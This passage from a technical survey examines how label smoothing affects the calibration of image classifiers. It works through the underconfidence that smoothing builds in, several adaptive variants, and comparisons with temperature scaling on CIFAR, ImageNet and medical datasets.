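Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but say they tested none of them separately. Label smoothing and mixup are the regularisers most often suspected, because both train the network on targets below 1.

Minderer and colleagues trained networks, separate from these checkpoints, with different amounts of label smoothing and found that it lowered confidence. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025), a study of seabed photographs, label smoothing often raised the raw ECE by making networks underconfident, and temperature scaling brought the ECE back to near the level of ordinary training. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes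 mixup as tending to cause underconfidence too, but this is background from earlier work, not the paper's own result.

In the 2021 comparison, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family and, according to Minderer and colleagues, the only one trained with label smoothing. They say that smoothing may explain the underconfidence. But this family also differed from the others in learning from labels that an earlier network had produced, with noise added during training.

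A short calculation shows that label smoothing could produce an error as large as ConvNeXt's. Suppose a network would be calibrated without smoothing and gives its top class a probability p. If it instead learns the smoothed targets exactly, it gives that class a probability of

(1 − α)p + α/K

where K is the number of classes. With the common setting α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, an average confidence of 86.2% becomes 77.6%. The network would be underconfident by 8.6 percentage points, close to ConvNeXt's raw ECE of 9.4%. The match may be a coincidence, since a network trained without smoothing would probably be somewhat overconfident, which would offset part of the effect.

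The training recipes that Galil and colleagues collected for vision transformers complicate this account. Three of the seven recipes produced the group of models that was best calibrated and best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. In the table below, the numbers for mixup and CutMix are strength settings.

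| Recipe | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix | Dropout | Batch size | In the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 0.1 | No | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| Revised recipe with tuned augmentation | 0.1 | Varied | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| Training that seeks flat minima of the loss | 0.1 | No | No | Yes | 4,096 | Yes |
| DeiT | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No | 1,024 | No |
| DeiT3 | No | 0.8 | 1.0 | No | 2,048 | No |
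| DeiT3 with pretraining | 0.1 | No | 1.0 | No | 2,048 | No |
| Torchvision library | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No | 512 | No |

If the table is right, label smoothing does not by itself lead to poor calibration, because all three of the best recipes include it. But the table conflicts with Minderer and colleagues' statement that only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent used smoothing, since their study also included vision transformers. The two groups may have tested different checkpoints. Smoothing during pretraining may also have little effect on the final confidences if fine-tuning on ImageNet does not use it.

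Galil and colleagues doubt that heavy data augmentation explains the difference, because two of the best recipes used none. They name batch size (the number of images per training step) as the only remaining candidate, but CutMix and dropout separate the two groups equally well. The two recipes show that good calibration doesn't require augmentation, but CutMix could still make calibration worse. The seven recipes differ in too many ways to determine which setting matters.

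Vishniakov and colleagues' label-trained vision transformer was a pretrained DeiT3, which the table lists with both label smoothing and CutMix. Its slight underconfidence and the underconfidence of Albzour and Lam's cervical-cell networks fit the idea that softened targets are responsible, but neither study compared its networks with versions trained on unsoftened targets. The link between underconfidence and the training recipe therefore remains an inference for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Hekler and colleagues note that testing it would mean retraining large networks many times, changing the architecture, the pretraining data and the regularisers one at a time.

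## How label smoothing changes confidence, and its effect on raw ECE

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to slightly less, so a network can no longer keep reducing its training loss by making its logits ever larger. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) credits the technique to Szegedy and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 to make an ImageNet classifier more accurate. It cut that classifier's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%, and many leading image classifiers have used it since. Label smoothing usually changes raw ECE by much more than this, and can either raise or lower it.

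### The smoothed target and its loss

Let yₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. With K classes, the smoothed target for class k is

(1 − α)yₖ + α/K

The strength α is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). With 100 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.901 for the true class and 0.001 for each of the others.

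Training still minimises cross-entropy, but now between the smoothed targets and the network's probabilities. Cross-entropy is a sum weighted by the targets, so it splits into two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × [−log p(true class)] + α × [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

The first bracket is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when all classes have the same probability, 1/K, so it pulls the output towards a uniform distribution. The table shows both losses for one training image in a 100-class problem with α = 0.1, assuming the network divides the remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes.

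| Probability of the true class | Ordinary cross-entropy | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.815 |
| 0.901 | 0.104 | 0.778 |
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.920 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.140 |

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's probability approaches 1, but the smoothed loss is lowest at 0.901 and rises after that. Once the true class is far ahead, widening its lead reduces the first bracketed term by less and less, while the second grows almost in proportion to the lead.

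Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, describe the same effect using the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit. In the example, smoothing changes this derivative from p − 1 to p − 0.901, where p is the predicted probability of the true class, so training lowers that logit whenever p is above 0.901.

The smoothed loss is therefore lowest at a finite gap between the true class's logit and each of the others:

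gap = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For 100 classes, the logit gap is 7.55 at α = 0.05 and 6.80 at α = 0.1. The gap also grows with the number of classes. At α = 0.1, it is 4.51 for 10 classes and 9.11 for 1,000, because the true class needs a larger gap to keep about 90% of the probability when there are more classes.

### Built-in underconfidence

Label smoothing deliberately biases the training targets, and even unlimited training data would not remove the bias. Suppose that 90% of a group of similar images belong to one class out of 100. At α = 0.1, the target for that class is 0.901 on the images that belong to it and 0.001 on the rest, which averages 0.811. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so an ideally trained network gives the class a probability of 0.811, although the true value is 0.90.

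In general, if η is the true probability of a class, the smoothed loss is lowest at

(1 − α)η + α/K

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that label smoothing is not a proper loss. The prediction falls short of the true probability η by α(η − 1/K). In the example, the shortfall is 0.089 at η = 0.9 and 0.049 at η = 0.5, so smoothing lowers the most confident predictions most. The classes keep their order, so the predicted class does not change.

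The average shortfall over all predictions is α × (accuracy − 1/K), which gives the 8.6 points calculated earlier for a network as accurate as ConvNeXt. With two classes and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 5 points, close to the 5.3% that Albzour and Lam measured for their underconfident cervical-cell network.

Label smoothing lowers confidence, so it reduces ECE only if the network would otherwise be overconfident. If a network trained without smoothing is overconfident by 4 percentage points at every confidence level, lowering each confidence by 4 points brings the ECE to zero, and lowering it by more than 8 makes the ECE higher than before.

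### Tight clusters in the last layer

Müller and colleagues looked at how smoothing changes a network's features, which are the numbers that the layer just before the logits produces for each image. Each class has its own set of weights, which they call its template, and the class's logit is the product of the features x and the template wₖ. This product is related to the distance between the two:

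‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·wₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

‖x‖² is the same for all classes and cancels in the softmax, and ‖wₖ‖² usually differs little between classes. A high logit therefore means the features are close to that class's template. Since all wrong classes have the same smoothed target, the loss is lowest when an image's features are near the correct template and equally far from all the others. This best position is the same for every training image of a class, so their features should cluster there.

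Müller and colleagues picked three classes, found the plane through the three classes' templates, and projected the images' features onto it. Without smoothing, the training images formed broad clusters. With α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle. This happened on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with three convolutional networks, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

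Müller and colleagues found that this tightening removes information about how much an image resembles other classes. They plotted images from two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, alongside tench, a kind of fish. In the ordinary network, the images varied continuously between the poodle and tench clusters, so the features reflected how much each poodle resembled a tench. In the smoothed network, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench template, and almost none of this information remained.

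The missing information matters in knowledge distillation. On handwritten digits, a teacher network made fewer errors with label smoothing than with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but a smaller network made more errors when it learned from the smoothed teacher (0.91% against 0.74%). Losing this information can also limit how much temperature scaling improves a smoothed network.

Müller and colleagues found that the clusters were less tight on new images than in training. On CIFAR-100 validation images, a cluster that had been very tight spread towards the centre of the triangle, and its images covered the full range of confidence. If the clusters had stayed equally tight, nearly all predictions would have had the same confidence, and a network with many errors would still have been badly overconfident.

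### Measured changes in raw ECE

Müller and colleagues also compared raw ECE with and without label smoothing. Smoothing with a strength of α = 0.05 reduced the ECE of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%. For Inception-v4, a convolutional network for ImageNet, ECE fell from 7.1% to 3.5% at α = 0.1, a value they had not tuned extensively.

The drop on CIFAR-100 is larger than the change in the targets can explain directly. Smoothing with α = 0.05 lowers the target for the true class by only 5 points. The ordinary network was about 72% accurate and overconfident throughout, so its average confidence was about 87%. The smoothed network had similar accuracy and an ECE of 2.4%, so its average confidence was at most about 75%. Confidence on new images fell by at least about 12 points.

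The limit on the logit gap is a likely explanation. Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a logit 12 higher than each of 99 others on its training images, and a typical new image has 80% of that gap. The confidence is above 0.999 on the training images and 0.993 on the new one. If smoothing reduces the training gap to 7.55, confidence on the training images falls only to 0.95, but confidence on the new image, still with 80% of the gap, falls to 0.81. The softmax curve is flat near 1 and steeper below it, so smoothing can lower confidence slightly on training images and much more on less clear ones.

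Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found similarly large reductions. They trained a ResNet-32 five times on each of several datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They tried five smoothing strengths from 0.01 to 0.09 and kept the one with the lowest ECE.

| Dataset | Best α | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed |
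|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.01 | 3.03% | 1.84% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 64.6% | 63.7% |

They chose α on the test images, which favours smoothing. Picking whichever of the five settings did best by chance probably accounts for no more than a few tenths of a point, since repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Smoothing benefits more from having its strength tuned to each dataset, an advantage that a user with a default setting would not have. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be explained by choosing α this way.

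Wang and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams and found that the smoothed networks, despite their low ECE, were still overconfident on uncertain images. They concluded that smoothing mainly matches average confidence to overall accuracy. This fits the formula for the shortfall, which is largest for the most certain predictions and falls to zero as the true probability approaches 1/K.

Horowitz and Gal obtained more mixed results in 2026. For each method, they chose the settings and training epoch that gave the lowest loss on validation images. For label smoothing, they tried α = 0.05 and 0.1. One of their datasets was Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 of the ImageNet classes.

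| Dataset and network | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed | NLL, ordinary | NLL, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46% | 3.98% | 0.207 | 0.229 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.75% | 1.64% | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90% | 1.39% | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 8.19% | 3.41% | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.75% | 4.63% | 1.470 | 1.482 |

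Smoothing reduced ECE in four of the five cases but raised it for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. That network had the lowest ECE to begin with, so it had the least overconfidence to offset. Choosing the epoch by validation loss probably helped the ordinary networks, because it tends to select an epoch before the logits reach their full size.

NLL got worse in three cases. The clearest example is the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell by three quarters and accuracy hardly changed, but NLL rose. Part of the increase probably comes from the small probability that smoothing assigns to every wrong class, including those that clearly don't fit the image.

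### How the best strength depends on the dataset

Wang and colleagues found that a small change in α could raise ECE considerably, and that the best α differed between datasets. The best α was lowest on SVHN, where the network was most accurate, and highest on CIFAR-100, where the network was least accurate. The best α for CIFAR-100 was the highest they tried, so a higher value might have done better.

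To check the link with accuracy, they trained networks on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images, from 3,000 to 40,000, and allowed α values up to 0.25. With more training images, accuracy rose and the best α kept falling. This would be expected if smoothing works by offsetting overconfidence, since networks trained on more images are usually less overconfident.

Accuracy is only a rough guide to the right smoothing strength, however. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used held-out images to choose α, in steps of 0.01 up to 0.1. The best value was 0.07 for a CIFAR-100 network with 79% accuracy but 0.02 for an ImageNet network with 78% accuracy. The ImageNet network was trained on far more images and was probably less overconfident relative to its error rate. With α tuned this way, smoothing lowered the ECE of a Wide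 ResNet from 2.5% to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1% to 2.8% on CIFAR-100.

In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) show the effect of too much smoothing by training a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with increasing values of α. The last column gives the underconfidence that the formula α × (accuracy − 1/K) predicts for a network that would be calibrated without smoothing.

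| α | Accuracy | Measured ECE | Predicted underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 65.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 65.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 65.4% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 0.3 | 65.6% | 18.0% | 19.5% |

At α = 0.1 and above, smoothing gave worse calibration than ordinary training, and ECE grew almost exactly as the formula predicts. The close match is partly luck, because the ordinary network was not perfectly calibrated. But it suggests that at α = 0.1, a common default, smoothing had already removed the network's overconfidence and was making it underconfident. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point throughout, so it did not reveal the worse calibration.

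Confidence fell here by about as much as the targets changed, but on Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network it fell by more than twice as much. Smoothing lowers confidence more in a network that fits its training images very closely, because that network has large logits to reduce. A network with moderate logits loses little confidence beyond the built-in shortfall. A smoothing strength that suits one network can therefore be much too high for another with the same number of classes.

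### Penalising only large logit gaps

Several variants try to avoid the built-in underconfidence. Liu and colleagues showed that label smoothing behaves approximately like a penalty on the distance between the highest logit and each of the others. The penalty is there however short the distance, so it always pulls the logits towards equality. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, leaves distances below a margin m alone:

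loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

Here z_max is the highest logit. For logits of 12, 3 and 1 and a margin of 10, the distances from z_max are 0, 9 and 11. Only the last exceeds the margin, by 1, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1. On a dataset with 200 classes, this margin allows a confidence of 0.991 before any penalty applies, while ordinary smoothing with α = 0.05 has a target of 0.950 for the correct class.

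For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 5.85% with ordinary training, 2.79% with label smoothing and 1.16% with the margin version. For a ResNet-101 on photographs of 200 bird species, the corresponding figures were 6.75%, 5.16% and 2.78%. When Liu and colleagues set the margin to zero, the results were close to those of label smoothing, which supports their account of what smoothing does.

The comparison favoured the margin method in one respect, because Liu and colleagues tuned the margin on validation images for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet but took label smoothing's α = 0.05 from earlier papers. With a margin of 20, well above the best value, the ECE was about 3% on both datasets, no better than label smoothing overall.

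The gain also depends on the choice of bins. With equal-mass bins, the CIFAR-10 calibration errors were 3.85% for label smoothing and 3.18% for the margin version, a much smaller difference than with equal-width bins. The margin network's error is nearly three times as large with equal-mass bins, probably because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the fullest equal-width bins.

Park and colleagues made the penalty grow with the excess. They first showed that several losses designed for calibration change the training gradient as label smoothing does, by shifting the targets, and differ only in how far they shift them and for which images. Some make very small shifts at high confidence, where shifting matters most. One loss lowers the target of the predicted class in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. This factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but 0.01 at 0.99.

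Their method, ACLS, has no effect until a logit distance exceeds a margin. Beyond that, the shift increases in proportion to the excess, and it lowers the target of the predicted class as well as raising the others. (Margin-based smoothing only raises the targets of the other classes.) Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
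| Ordinary cross-entropy | 74.0% | 9.10% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 2.33% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 75.4% | 4.07% |
| ACLS | 75.7% | 1.02% |

With 50,000 validation images, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Margin-based smoothing did worse than plain smoothing here, although it had done better on the smaller datasets. Horowitz and Gal also found that it had a lower ECE than plain smoothing in only two of their five image settings.

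### Adjusting the strength during training

Other variants change α as the network learns. Qin and colleagues proposed adaptive label smoothing (AdaLS), which measures average confidence and accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and moves the target for the true class by a small multiple of the difference. The target goes down slightly if confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.90, for example, and goes up if the network is underconfident.

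They also developed a version that sets a separate strength for each of ten groups of images. To form the groups, they measured how small a deliberate change to the pixels would make the network switch its answer. Ordinary networks were most overconfident on the images that were easiest to disturb, at least on the CIFAR datasets, so these images generally need more smoothing. The average ECEs over four training runs of a Wide ResNet were:

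| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Label smoothing, tuned α | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| AdaLS, one strength for all images | 1.23% | 2.65% |
| AdaLS with ten groups | 0.64% | 2.27% |

With a single strength, the automatic adjustment did about as well as a search over fixed values, so its benefit is convenience. Grouping the images improved the results further. The 0.64% on CIFAR-10 is not far above the noise floor of about 0.4%. The best results required searching for new pixel changes during training, which is slow. Finding them once in advance, with an ordinary network, gave 2.6% on CIFAR-100 instead of 2.3%. Both versions need labelled held-out images, as temperature scaling does.

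*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) presents a method, FeDLaS, that sets the smoothing strength separately for every image at every training step, without held-out labels. It uses the size of the image's features as a sign of the network's confidence and compares it with a running average over recent images. A small additional network determines whether the method treats the prediction as overconfident or underconfident. If the features are large, the method smooths the label more in the first case and less in the second.

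The strength can range from zero to twice the base value. For an image whose feature size is one standard deviation above average, a base α of 0.05 becomes 0.098 in the overconfident case and 0.002 in the underconfident case. The same adjustment can apply to the margin-based penalty.

Bahavan and colleagues also reran the earlier smoothing methods three times each, so their results allow a more even comparison, but they took the figures for ordinary training from earlier work. The table gives the average ECEs in per cent.

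| Training | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.73 | 4.97 | 5.85 | 5.74 | 13.59 | 12.94 |
| Label smoothing | 2.56 | 2.04 | 3.59 | 3.07 | 5.42 | 6.08 |
| FeDLaS with label smoothing | 1.77 | 2.56 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 4.29 | 7.48 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 1.45 | 1.81 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 5.00 | 6.10 |
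| FeDLaS with margin | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 4.42 | 4.51 |
| ACLS | 1.37 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 2.22 | 7.05 | 7.09 |

All the smoothing methods gave much lower ECE than ordinary training, but the differences among them are less certain. FeDLaS lowered the ECE of plain label smoothing in four of the six settings and raised it in two. It lowered the ECE of the margin version in all six, but by less than 0.3 points in four of them. The noise floor for 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images is about 1%, so the best results there are close to the lowest ECE that can be reliably measured.

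In the rerun, ACLS had an ECE of 2.32% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, about twice the 1.12% that Park and colleagues had reported, and on CIFAR-100 it had a higher ECE than plain label smoothing. The ECE of plain smoothing rose from 2.79% in Liu and colleagues' experiment to 3.59% on the same network and dataset. Reductions in ECE of less than a percentage point in a single paper should therefore carry little weight.

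Bahavan and colleagues say that ordinary and margin-based smoothing reduce overconfidence but increase underconfidence, while FeDLaS reduces both. For the margin version on CIFAR-100, the overconfident part of the ECE fell only from 2.62 to 2.27 points and the underconfident part from 2.38 to 2.15, so most of the error of each kind remained.

For medical images, disagreement between doctors can indicate how much to smooth each label. In *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing*, Wei, Torresani and colleagues (2022) used 3,152 images of colorectal polyps that seven pathologists had sorted into two types. Their simplest version replaces yₖ in the smoothing formula with the share of pathologists who chose class k. If five of the seven chose it and α = 0.1, the target is 0.69. Another version passes that share through an S-shaped curve.

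Over ten training runs, the average ECE was 8.9% for ordinary training, 3.2% for plain label smoothing, 5.3% for the simple agreement-based version and 2.8% for the S-shaped one. The ordinary network's ECE began to rise after about 30 epochs, while the networks with agreement-based targets stayed well calibrated. These results are not enough to conclude that agreement-based targets are better than plain smoothing, because the evaluation set had only 977 images, which puts the noise floor at roughly 2% to 3.5%. Wei and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its results on those same images.

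### Smoothing across similar images

Horowitz and Gal's method, NeSCal, adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. Partway through training, it finds the ten training images whose features are most similar to those of each image, then penalises differences between their predicted distributions. The penalty's weight declines over the remaining epochs. Because the targets are still 0 and 1, NeSCal does not build in the shortfall in confidence that label smoothing does.

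Such a penalty can remove errors that differ between neighbours but not errors that they share. Suppose two similar images each have an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and the network's confidences are 0.95 and 0.85. Setting both confidences to 0.90 reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.025 to 0.020, but leaves both predictions overconfident by 0.10. Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging two neighbours' confidences reduces the squared error only if their true chances of being correct differ by less than the errors in their confidences typically do.

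The raw results are consistent with this limit. NeSCal had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all five image settings, but plain label smoothing had a lower ECE than NeSCal in three of them. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the ECE was 5.90% for ordinary training, 3.95% for NeSCal and 1.39% for label smoothing. NeSCal still had a lower NLL than label smoothing in all five settings. Random neighbours gave a higher NLL than real ones in all three tests, so the benefit came from comparing similar images and not merely from making predictions more alike.

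## Label smoothing compared with temperature scaling

Label smoothing alone can cut ECE by several percentage points, but so can fitting a temperature after ordinary training. Anyone with labelled held-out images can fit a temperature to a network trained with or without smoothing. For them, smoothing improves calibration only if the smoothed network still has lower ECE after both are temperature-scaled.

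### How much temperature scaling removes

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections. One of them, vector scaling, gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset. They fitted two others, isotonic regression and histogram binning, separately for each class. The table gives the ECE of some of their networks. Birds is a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

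| Dataset | Network | Raw | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 0.81% | 0.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 4.99% | 2.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 15.00% | 2.32% | 2.57% | 5.85% | 3.01% |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 5.22% | 4.34% |
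| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | 4.77% | 4.36% |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in every row except CIFAR-10, where all the corrections were within about 0.3 points of each other. Vector scaling learned almost the same multiplier for every class, so one multiplier for all classes was enough. Matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones, which requires 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It raised the ECE of the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% when fitted to 5,000 held-out images.

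ECE can be misleading on its own. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered ResNet-152's ECE by about a percentage point, but it also changed many of the predicted classes, which temperature scaling never does, and the error rate rose from 22.3% to 48.1%.

### Smoothed and ordinary networks after rescaling

In 2021 Wang and colleagues applied post-hoc calibration to the networks trained with label smoothing, whose raw ECE had been much lower than that of ordinary networks. They searched for the best temperature on 5,000 held-out images. They also tried histogram binning with 15 bins, applied only to the confidence in the predicted class. The table gives average ECEs over five training runs.

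| Dataset | Network | Temperature scaling, ordinary | Temperature scaling, smoothed | Histogram binning, ordinary | Histogram binning, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-32 | 0.72% | 1.35% | 0.68% | 0.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 0.95% | 2.54% | 0.74% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.77% | 2.68% | 0.99% | 0.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 1.35% | 1.37% | 1.27% | 2.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 1.29% | 1.89% | 1.21% | 1.72% |

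After temperature scaling, the ordinary network had the lower ECE in every row. Given the spread across the five runs, the differences on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, the difference is borderline for the ResNet-110 and negligible for the ResNet-32. A perfectly calibrated network with the ResNet-32's accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 1% on this test set by chance, so a small difference there would have been undetectable. After histogram binning, the difference is significant only for the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training again gave the lower ECE.

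Temperature scaling did little for the smoothed ResNet-32s because their fitted temperatures were close to 1, and dividing the logits by such a number hardly changes them. The temperatures were 1.11 on SVHN, 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.82, 2.51 and 2.19 for the ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the smoothed network's ECE only from 2.72% to 2.54%.

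These smoothed networks used the strength α that gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling. Someone planning to apply temperature scaling would not choose α this way, but smoothing still compares poorly at other strengths on CIFAR-10.

| α | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 0.74% |
| 0.01 | 4.32% | 1.47% | 1.04% |
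| 0.03 | 3.24% | 2.50% | 0.91% |
| 0.05 | 2.72% | 2.54% | 0.94% |
| 0.07 | 3.01% | 2.63% | 0.90% |
| 0.09 | 4.07% | 3.00% | 1.07% |

Raw ECE fell and then rose as the smoothing strength α increased, while ECE after temperature scaling only rose. Even the weakest smoothing gave a significantly higher ECE after scaling than no smoothing. On CIFAR-100 the strength made little difference, and ECE after scaling stayed between 1.3% and 1.6%.

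Wang and colleagues had not tuned these networks for accuracy, and the ResNet-110 was only 63% accurate on CIFAR-100. They later repeated the comparison with smaller training batches, which raised the ResNet-110's accuracy to 75%. After temperature scaling, its ECE was clearly lower with ordinary training (1.6%) than with smoothing (3.3%). The advantage of ordinary training on CIFAR-100 may therefore depend on how well the network has learned the task.

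### Why a smoothed network is harder to correct

Wang and colleagues describe the smoothed networks as better calibrated but less calibratable, meaning that they are harder to improve with post-hoc methods. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two classes, and 80% of the test images are easy and 20% are hard.

| Images | Accuracy | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, T = 4 | Smoothed, raw | Smoothed, T = 0.79 |
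|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ECE | | 0.055 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

The ordinary network's logits are four times too large on every image, so a single temperature corrects all its confidences. The smoothed network is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. Its best temperature raises its confidence on both, which improves calibration on the easy images but worsens it on the hard ones. The smoothed network therefore has a lower ECE than the ordinary network before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE afterwards.

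Real smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 show some of this pattern, since they were still overconfident on uncertain images after temperature scaling. Histogram binning would correct both networks in the example perfectly, because it can lower one confidence and raise another. This fits the results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where binning removed most of the difference between ordinary and smoothed training.

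Wang and colleagues also argue that smoothing discards information about which images are hard. They measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. Networks usually learn easy images first, so a late epoch suggests a hard image. They then compared the highest logits of images learned at different times.

With ordinary training, the highest logits covered a wide range and partly separated early-learned from late-learned images. With smoothing, the range was much narrower and the two groups overlapped almost completely. The overlap is the better evidence, because a narrower range by itself could come from dividing all the logits by a constant. It also agrees with the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues saw in the last layer. But both observations are mainly of training images, and the clusters were looser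 on new ones.

Wang and colleagues also tracked ECE after temperature scaling during training, choosing the best temperature on the test images after every epoch. With smoothing, this ECE began to rise around the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier. A badly fitted temperature cannot be the cause, because each epoch used the best one. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the network starts to fit the hard images then, while smoothing limits its confidence on the easy ones, so the two become hard to tell apart.

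### What a regulariser has to improve

ECE cannot show whether a network has lost information about its images, but a proper loss can, through its refinement error. Temperature scaling leaves that part unchanged, so for any proper loss

loss after temperature scaling = refinement error + remaining calibration error

A regulariser can therefore help after rescaling only by lowering the refinement error or by leaving a miscalibration that is easier to correct.

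The table shows the results of this test for label smoothing and stochastic depth (random skipping of layers). The CIFAR-100 figures come from Guo and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from Wang and colleagues, who used α = 0.05.

| Dataset | Training | Raw NLL | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100 | Stochastic depth | 1.116 | 0.861 |
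| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.468 | 0.294 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The network with stochastic depth had the lower NLL both before and after rescaling. It also made fewer errors (24.9% against 27.8%), so at least part of its advantage came from better discrimination between classes. Guo and colleagues followed each design's published training recipe, so other differences in training may have contributed. The smoothed network had a lower NLL than the ordinarily trained one before rescaling, but a clearly higher one afterwards. The Brier scores reversed in the same way, falling from 0.158 to 0.141 with ordinary training but only from 0.154 to 0.153 with smoothing.

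Not all of the smoothed network's higher loss comes from lost information. With ten classes and α = 0.05, training holds the probability of the true class near 0.955 even on the clearest images. This adds about 0.046 to the NLL on each of them, although the network almost always classifies them correctly. A temperature of 0.96 removes little of this extra loss, but a more flexible correction could remove most of it. The extra loss may account for around half of the 0.072 difference in NLL, and the rest could be higher refinement error.

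### Abstaining on uncertain images

Selective classification tests more directly whether confidence separates right from wrong answers. The classifier answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person. Coverage is the share of images that get an answer from the classifier, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Only the order of the confidences matters, so temperature scaling makes little difference.

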